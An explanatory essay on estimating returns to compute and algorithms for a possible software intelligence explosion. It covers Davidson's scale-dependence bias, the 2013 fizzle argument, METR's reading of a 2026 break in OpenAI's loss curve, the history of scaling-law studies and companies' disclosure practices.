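Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a network design in which only some of the parameters process each token. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, it might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

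This affects estimates of r because companies have kept increasing their compute. If researchers discovered the design when runs were small, a company measuring its benefit today would credit the algorithm with a gain that depended on buying far more chips. That extra gain would not occur with fixed hardware, so estimates of r from past data are too high for an intelligence explosion that relies on software alone.

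Davidson illustrates the size of the error with another invented case. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, which gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. He guesses that rumors of tenfold gains per year are based on this kind of calculation. The company can remove the bias by training a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

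The correction could lower an estimate of r = 1.25 to 0.95, just below the threshold, because a gain of 3.3 is 1.74 doublings and a gain of 2.5 is only 1.32. However, Davidson expects the real bias to be small, since he thinks companies compare their methods every few months and compute grows too little in that time to inflate the result much. Once a company has adopted an algorithm, the algorithm's later benefits appear in the scaling curve of the current methods, and the company counts them as returns to hardware.

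He admits that he is guessing how companies measure, and he asks them to publish the data. The bias could also run the other way. Porian and colleagues found that careful tuning lowered loss much more in small runs than in large ones, so a company that scaled up after such an improvement would underestimate the gain at fixed compute. Patel and Han's runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and may have been too small to show much of the benefit of designs meant for large models.

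Fixed hardware could also prevent discoveries. If some algorithms work only at a scale nobody has tried, a company that can't enlarge its runs may never find them. In his earlier post, Davidson lists this among the reasons progress could still hit a bottleneck.

### The fizzle argument against the evidence

The 2013 fizzle argument has several premises, and the scaling results affect each of them differently.

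One premise is that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For loss, this is roughly true and may even overstate the return on hardware. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers a language model's loss only to about 71% of its starting value, and the corrected DeepMind formula has a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Elo ratings in chess and Hex fit the premise almost exactly until play is perfect. But loss is of little use in itself, and performance in other units has grown faster. In the Llama and Qwen models, time horizon rose as a power of compute, so a thousandfold increase multiplied it by about 23. If time horizon had instead grown logarithmically from one hour at 1,024 units of compute, the same increase would only have doubled it.

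Language-model efficiency doubled about every eight months for more than a decade, which is evidence against another premise, that researchers use up the easy improvements quickly. But the field also employed more and more people over that time, so each improvement may have become harder to find. The parameter r measures this change in difficulty, and nobody has estimated it well. Patel and Han's split also suggests a reason for caution. Most of the gain in their small models came from better training text, and filtering web pages may not keep producing gains indefinitely.

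The next step in the argument is to add the gain from each round to the original work, which gives log(w + log(w)). This step is wrong for algorithms, because an algorithmic gain multiplies the effective compute of all the hardware the AI already has. With the earlier 1,024 units of work, an algorithm twice as efficient would let the AI start the next round with the equivalent of 2,048 units instead of 1,034, and gain a full point instead of a seventieth of one. The process could still fizzle, since the AI has to find such an algorithm every round and each may take more work than the last. Whether it does depends on whether r is high enough.

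Finally, buyers did not act as they do in the argument's scenario, in which chip progress ends because faster chips achieve so little that nobody will pay for another factory. OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, even though its researchers had published the shallow loss curve in 2020, so a small reduction in loss was evidently worth a great deal of money.

The fizzle argument was therefore right that hardware yields steeply diminishing returns, in the units researchers can measure best, but its conclusion does not follow. A fizzle remains possible if research itself yields steeply diminishing returns.

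### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

If AI were already speeding up AI research, the loss of a company's models might start to fall faster than its hardware alone could explain. METR's analysis of OpenAI's record, published on November 24, 2026, attracted attention for this reason. Cotra and Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, METR puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

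Scaling laws alone suggest that if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each drop is smaller than the last. With tenfold growth a year and an exponent of 0.178, a reducible loss of 0.30 would fall by 0.10 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.04 in the third.

A scaling law can also convert METR's two rates into growth in effective compute. The table uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, and the first two rows start from a loss of 0.90.

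| Period | Fall in loss | Implied growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 a year | 1.6-fold a year |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 a year | 45-fold a year |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, March 2023 to November 2026 | 0.149 in total | 2.7-fold a year |

These figures are rough because the exponent comes from web text, while OpenAI measured code. With the exponent of 0.178, assuming a floor of 0.5 or 0.6 changes the 45 to 16 or 62, but the last row stays between 2.0 and 2.7.

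The rate in the last row is surprisingly low, below even the 3.5-fold yearly improvement that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to better algorithms alone. OpenAI's pretraining improved at an unremarkable rate over the whole period, but progress looks too slow in the years before 2026 and too fast in the months afterwards.

### Explanations for the break

That pattern fits gw's account of a backlog of research and unused chips. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so another run could have fit in that gap. On this account, ordinary human research and a catch-up in compute explain the break. gw calls this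 the null hypothesis, without claiming it is definitely true, and faults METR for leaving it out.

AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences, and the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra wrote it in her own name and without access to the unredacted report. A company crosses the threshold when its capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating that research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which depends on the whole research loop.

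nostalgebraist's less dramatic reading is that Anthropic simply had its own jump from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. The frontier didn't speed up twice to reach four times its old pace, as one might expect if AI research assistants had added a second boost. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's jump in 2024, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

Reinforcement learning can't explain a falling pretraining loss, however, and Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster. By the figures that 机器之心 reports, it fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year over the next seven months. That rate roughly doubled, whereas OpenAI's changed sevenfold. If AI assistance speeds up both companies' pretraining by a similar factor, something else must explain most of OpenAI's break. Much of Anthropic's doubling also disappears without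 one unreleased model, the kind METR left out of its fit for OpenAI.

The break could also be partly a measurement artifact. Toby Ord worries that a test on code favors newer models. Ivanov's results for open-weight models are evidence against this, and Mowshowitz also doubts it, but OpenAI may still have changed its own training mixture. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". Such a gain would be real for a company that sells coding tools, but it would be weaker evidence of general ability.

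OpenAI may also have changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, loss per token would be higher, which would hide some of OpenAI's progress in 2023 and 2024. The first line would then be too flat and METR's ratio too large, but the tokenizer change could not cause the steep fall in 2026.

The catch-up in research and compute is the simplest explanation for most of OpenAI's break, though AI assistance probably contributed. The two explanations imply different loss curves in 2027. If the break came mainly from catch-up, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI assistance compounds, the curve should stay steep or become steeper.

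### Loss against date, not compute

OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted their losses against dates. This makes it impossible to tell whether a lower loss came from more chips or better methods, and both k and r depend on that distinction. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On that plot, a model whose loss fell only because its training run was larger would lie on the old methods' curve, while better algorithms or text would put a model below it.

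The closest public substitute is Sam McCandlish's remark that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (many of them far less, according to 机器之心). The remark gives no exact figure for any of these models and no information about how much compute their predecessors used. So it supports Kaplan's view that algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, but it does not show how much of the fall in loss algorithms account for.

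Davidson proposes that a company use its 2026 methods to train a model with the same compute as its 2025 model, and publish both losses. Outsiders could then separate the algorithmic gain from the hardware gain. If the company also reported how much its research effort had grown, in people, experimental chips and AI labor, they could calculate r without the bias from scale.

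## Which organizations produced the evidence, and why

Only a company that trains frontier models could make the comparison Davidson asks for. When Yudkowsky announced his work in 2013, by contrast, he hoped it would inspire economists, or modelers who knew some economics, to study the intelligence explosion.

### The 2013 research program

Yudkowsky proposed three steps. In Step One, a researcher would rewrite one person's informal view as growth curves, which are equations that relate an investment (such as computing power) to its return (such as performance). The researcher would also state which historical observations rule out which curves. On the fizzle view, for example, performance grows as the logarithm of compute. Chess ratings fit that curve, but the growth of hominid brains counts against its strictest versions, so the researcher would discard only those.

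In Step Two, researchers would put several people's views into a common format and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. In Step Three, they would combine everything into a single set of probabilities by starting from a very broad range of possible curves, giving more weight to simple ones, updating on the historical evidence, and calculating the chance of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected even a finished Step Three to answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or no. He thought the whole project would take a doctoral thesis or a well-funded team.

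He wanted investigators who had experience in mathematical economics or could at least set up and solve differential equations. They also had to know enough statistics to understand how a model with many parameters can fit past data well and still predict badly. They didn't need to know the literature on the intelligence explosion, since a newcomer could skim it and talk to the few people involved. MIRI would sponsor work only if the chance of getting real answers it didn't already have justified the cost. It also set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers, where it would publish its own results first.

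Yudkowsky doubted that he would learn much from an early formal model, because he already thought an intelligence explosion very likely and expected the model either to support his view or to be inconclusive. He thought the main benefit of a formal argument was that outside academics might find it easier to accept.

Yudkowsky's program relied on historical data, such as the evolution of the brain and the history of computer chips, and included no experiments. Investigators needed machine learning only to fit curves to the data. Yudkowsky was right that economic methods had little to contribute on the value of a thousandfold increase in computing power. But researchers could also study that value by training the same kind of system at many sizes and measuring the results, which the program didn't call for.

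### What MIRI produced

MIRI was moving away from questions of this kind when the work came out. In the *MIRI May Newsletter*, executive director Luke Muehlhauser described a party celebrating the institute's relaunch under a new name and its "transition to mathematical research". One of its core problems was how an AI that reasons by formal proof can trust a modified version of itself, and progress on that problem doesn't depend on knowing how much capability a faster computer adds.

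MIRI published one substantial piece of data on hardware, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from faster machines. MIRI's announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, lists the domains: programs that solve logic problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, a type of optimization problem, and some forms of machine learning. MIRI collected the data to help answer Yudkowsky's questions. Robin Hanson read an early draft on the mailing list and discussed one of the findings before MIRI released the report.

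Katja Grace, a visiting researcher, found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, which means hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined gains. That share is larger than one would expect from Yudkowsky's view that AI had always been mostly about software. It is close to what Whitfill and colleagues found for language models twelve years later, when they attributed 46% of the gains to algorithms.

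Grace's method divides up past progress, so it can't show what a system would gain from a thousand times as much computing power. Most of the programs in the six domains also don't learn. AI Impacts, a project that Grace went on to lead, summarizes the machine learning results as steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy, with faster recent gains on some vision tasks. Measuring progress by accuracy can make steady improvement look like stagnation. If a program's error falls from 20% to 10%, then to 5% and 2.5%, its accuracy rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5.

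Academics later studied the same subject on a larger scale. Working at MIT, Sherry and Thompson also used the published record for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), which covered algorithms from across computer science.

### Learning curves before 2013

Engineers were measuring how error falls with more training data long before Yudkowsky wrote. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs described a way to predict how well a classifier would perform after training on a large dataset, by fitting a power law with a floor to its results on small ones. Training was slow, and they wanted to drop weak designs before using much machine time on them.

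Michele Banko and Eric Brill worked at Microsoft, and their 2001 experiment used up to a billion words. They concluded that researchers might want to reconsider how they divided time and money between developing algorithms and collecting more text. Yudkowsky's question is similar, but it compares smarter researchers with more computing power instead of more data. Banko and Brill thought the size of their models grew "log-linearly" with the data. When Hestness and colleagues reexamined two types of those models in 2017, they estimated a power law with an exponent of about 0.72.

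The method and some results were already available in 2013. These earlier studies covered narrow tasks and varied the data more than the computing power, so they would not have answered Yudkowsky's question. But they show that someone could have started collecting the data he thought unlikely to appear.

### What the companies wanted to know

The three main scaling studies had practical aims.

| Study | Purpose | Computing used | Authors |
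|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Predict how much data and compute a better product needs | About 50 years of GPU time in total | Nine researchers at Baidu |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Find how loss depends on size, data and compute, and how to divide a compute budget | About 14 petaflop-days for the largest run | Ten at OpenAI, one of them also at Johns Hopkins University |
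| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Find the best model size for a given compute budget | About 6,800 petaflop-days for Chinchilla alone | A team at DeepMind |

A chip that delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 140 days for OpenAI's largest run and about 190 years for Chinchilla.

Baidu's team presented gathering data and adding computers as a safer investment than searching for new network designs, because a company could plan for them, while the search depends on "unreliable epiphany". Several team members had trained in computer architecture, the design of chips and computer systems, and part of the paper is advice to hardware designers. Hestness and colleagues wrote that each faster generation of chips would improve accuracy by a predictable step, and that designers could see from the curves which applications would benefit most. They also wrote that chips using less precise arithmetic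 can lower accuracy by up to 20%, but if they run faster, a developer may recover the loss by training a larger model on more data.

This is a direct statement about returns to hardware, four years after Yudkowsky asked, and the intended readers were chip designers.

OpenAI's two lead authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, were physicists, and Kaplan was a professor at Johns Hopkins. In a 2025 talk at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Kaplan recalled that people kept saying big data mattered, and he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. In their paper, Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a theory that would underlie their laws as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. They also recommended more work on splitting one model across many chips, because they expected larger models to keep improving. OpenAI trained GPT-3 within months of the paper.

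Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had the most specific problem, which was choosing a model's size before training it. A company usually knows how many chips it has and for how long, and it can train its largest model only once, so choosing the wrong size wastes the run.

Each of the three teams in the table included someone who had worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that a group at Baidu built in 2015. Gregory Diamos went on to work on Baidu's 2017 study, Dario Amodei guided OpenAI's 2020 study, and Erich Elsen worked on DeepMind's 2022 study. The Deep Speech 2 paper showed errors falling along a power law as the team added data, so much of the later evidence comes from people who had already seen the pattern in one commercial product. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said he had noticed at Baidu that speech models kept getting better as he enlarged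 them, gave them more data and trained them for longer.

### How unplanned the evidence was

MIRI neither commissioned the scaling results nor looked for people who could produce them, but OpenAI's researchers did have some interest in Yudkowsky's subject.

In 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the post *AI and Compute* at OpenAI. They found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They argued that the trend might well continue, and that this was a reason to start work on safety and misuse immediately. Two years earlier, Amodei had written a widely read list of AI safety problems with Paul Christiano and others.

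Christiano links the two research programs. Yudkowsky thanks him for feedback on the 2013 work, and Kaplan and colleagues thank him for discussions and comments on drafts of theirs. They also thank Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. The following year, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a large program on AI risk, partly funded Kaplan's work with Bahri and colleagues on explaining the laws. It also funded MIRI. In 2021, four of the ten OpenAI authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown) helped found Anthropic, saying that the company's main purpose was safety.

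This evidence is circumstantial. An acknowledgment shows who commented on a draft, not why the authors ran the experiments. The introduction and discussion of the 2020 paper give only scientific and practical reasons, and Kaplan recalls being motivated by curiosity. Most likely, some of the authors cared about how fast AI would improve and knew their curves were relevant to it, while the experiments also served OpenAI's plans to build larger models.

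Baidu's study came first, and its stated aims were better products and better chips. Even if nobody at OpenAI had worried about AI risk, some company would probably still have measured the scaling curves before spending heavily on a large model.

Research on scaling laws and research on recursive self-improvement have since converged. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain. He was discussing whether a loss curve could help prevent the process Yudkowsky described in 2013.

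### Whether it took a large computer

A common explanation for industry's lead is that only industry owned enough computers, and the amount of compute a scaling study needs partly supports this. Suppose a team trains seven models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The largest run uses 90% of the total. A university with a tenth of the total compute could therefore do the other six runs and fit nearly the same curve, but it could not check whether the curve holds at the largest scale.

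Two exponents that fit the small runs equally well can predict noticeably different losses at the largest scale. The company can train the large model and measure the actual loss, while an outsider is left with the uncertainty.

Finding the form of the laws didn't require a large computer. Jonathan Rosenfeld was a doctoral student at MIT when he and his colleagues published their joint formula for data and model size in 2019. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the paper appeared after they had finished their work and makes similar predictions. DeepMind's 2022 formula has the same form. In his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld writes that theorists have since explained the power law but not the floor, the error that remains however large the model and dataset become.

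The academic team's experiments covered too narrow a range of scales. Its largest text collection had about 100 million words, while OpenAI's had 16 billion. The form of the equation was right, but the fitted values could not be used to predict how a model of GPT-3's size would perform.

Andy Jones kept the cost of his study low by choosing a small problem, the board game Hex. The study took about 500 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 440,000 for Baidu's. Jones worked outside any laboratory, though he had advice from Kaplan and Christiano, and he later joined Anthropic. The study's main limitation is that skill at Hex is much narrower than general ability.

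Outsiders have also been good at finding mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected DeepMind's constants without training any models, using points recovered from a chart. In 2024, Porian and colleagues, most of them at universities, repeated OpenAI's 2020 experiment with more than 900 runs. By then, academics could run an experiment that had once taken a leading laboratory, but the companies' largest models had become far bigger.

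Large computers were therefore essential for showing that the curves continue to the scale of GPT-3 and beyond, but much less important for finding them. So a shortage of chips is only part of the reason MIRI didn't contribute. It could probably have paid for a modest learning-curve study in 2013, which would have been a start, though the results would have been limited because the Transformer was still four years away. MIRI's choice of method and its turn to mathematics seem to explain its absence better than its budget does.

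### From open publication to secrecy and back

Until 2022 the companies published nearly everything an outsider needed to reconstruct a scaling curve. DeepMind even published constants that rivals could use to divide their compute between model size and training data. OpenAI changed this in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gives no model size, training compute or details of the training data. OpenAI gave competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. The report's chart of OpenAI's successful loss forecast shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

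| Disclosure | Model size | Amount of training text | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | No | Only relative to GPT-4 | One chart |
| OpenAI's record, November 2026 | No | No | No | 13 models |
| Anthropic's record, December 2026 | No | No | An upper limit for most 2026 models | Every generation since Claude 1 |

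Companies had good commercial reasons to treat their loss curves as sensitive. 机器之心 explains that the curve directly reflects how good a company's data, network designs and algorithms are. Rivals who see the curve learn how far behind or ahead they are, and whether the company's large investment in pretraining has paid off.

When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in 2026, he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In 2023, OpenAI had cited safety as a reason to withhold information. The two positions are compatible, because details of how to build a model help others build one, while a loss figure mostly shows how far a company has got. But together they show that a company's appeal to safety doesn't by itself predict what it will disclose.

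Mowshowitz collected reactions to OpenAI's post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while and connected it with the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to develop common safety standards. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if the figures could not at first be compared between companies. Raschka described OpenAI's openness as "great and rare". Anthropic published its curve four days after Mowshowitz's post, and Kaplan conceded that laboratories seldom share such data.

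Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier. It gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

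METR had relied on private evidence before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on results Anthropic supplied from internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and on details of a staff survey. The November assessment's conclusions rest more heavily on material that readers can't see, which makes the claim of a roughly doubled pace difficult to check. Seeing the evidence might not settle the question, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

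According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspected that the unredacted report included Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic released some of the information in December that it had removed in November.

Companies have the most reason to hide the figures that outsiders most need. To estimate returns on cognitive reinvestment, a researcher has to know how much compute a new method saves and how much effort went into finding it, and a competitor would want to know the same things. A plot of loss against release date reveals less, which is probably why the companies chose that form.

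### What outsiders can still measure

Anyone with a modest budget can measure returns to compute at small scale and compare two algorithms by training both at several sizes. Baidu's team saw this as a main benefit of predictable curves, because researchers could test designs on small datasets and expect the better one to stay better on larger ones. This method works for many changes but fails for algorithms that help only in very large runs, and an outsider cannot know in advance which kind a new algorithm is.

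With open-weight models, researchers can take measurements at a much larger scale without any training. Ivanov tested models with up to a trillion parameters but had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. He published his code but not his test text, for copyright reasons, so anyone repeating the work has to collect the text again or ask him for it. The method also depends on companies continuing to release the pretrained version of a model along with the finished one.

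Outsiders studying frontier models depend on what companies disclose, and small differences in what they publish matter. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct DeepMind's formula because DeepMind had published a chart with a dot for each run. With only the fitted constants, they could have noticed that the formula disagreed with Chinchilla's own training ratio, but they could not have worked out the right formula. A company that wants others to check its scaling results should publish the size, training tokens and loss of each run, including the small ones, which make up most of the points on the curve and reveal less about the company's best model.

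Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also list further data that would help to interpret OpenAI's record. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The share of compute that goes to experiments is one of the inputs missing from estimates of r, and the share of research done by AI is relevant to how much labor each better model adds.

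Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have. The evaluators could run Davidson's test, which involves training a model with current methods on last year's compute, or watch Anthropic run it. Others could then calculate r only if Anthropic let the evaluators publish enough of the result.
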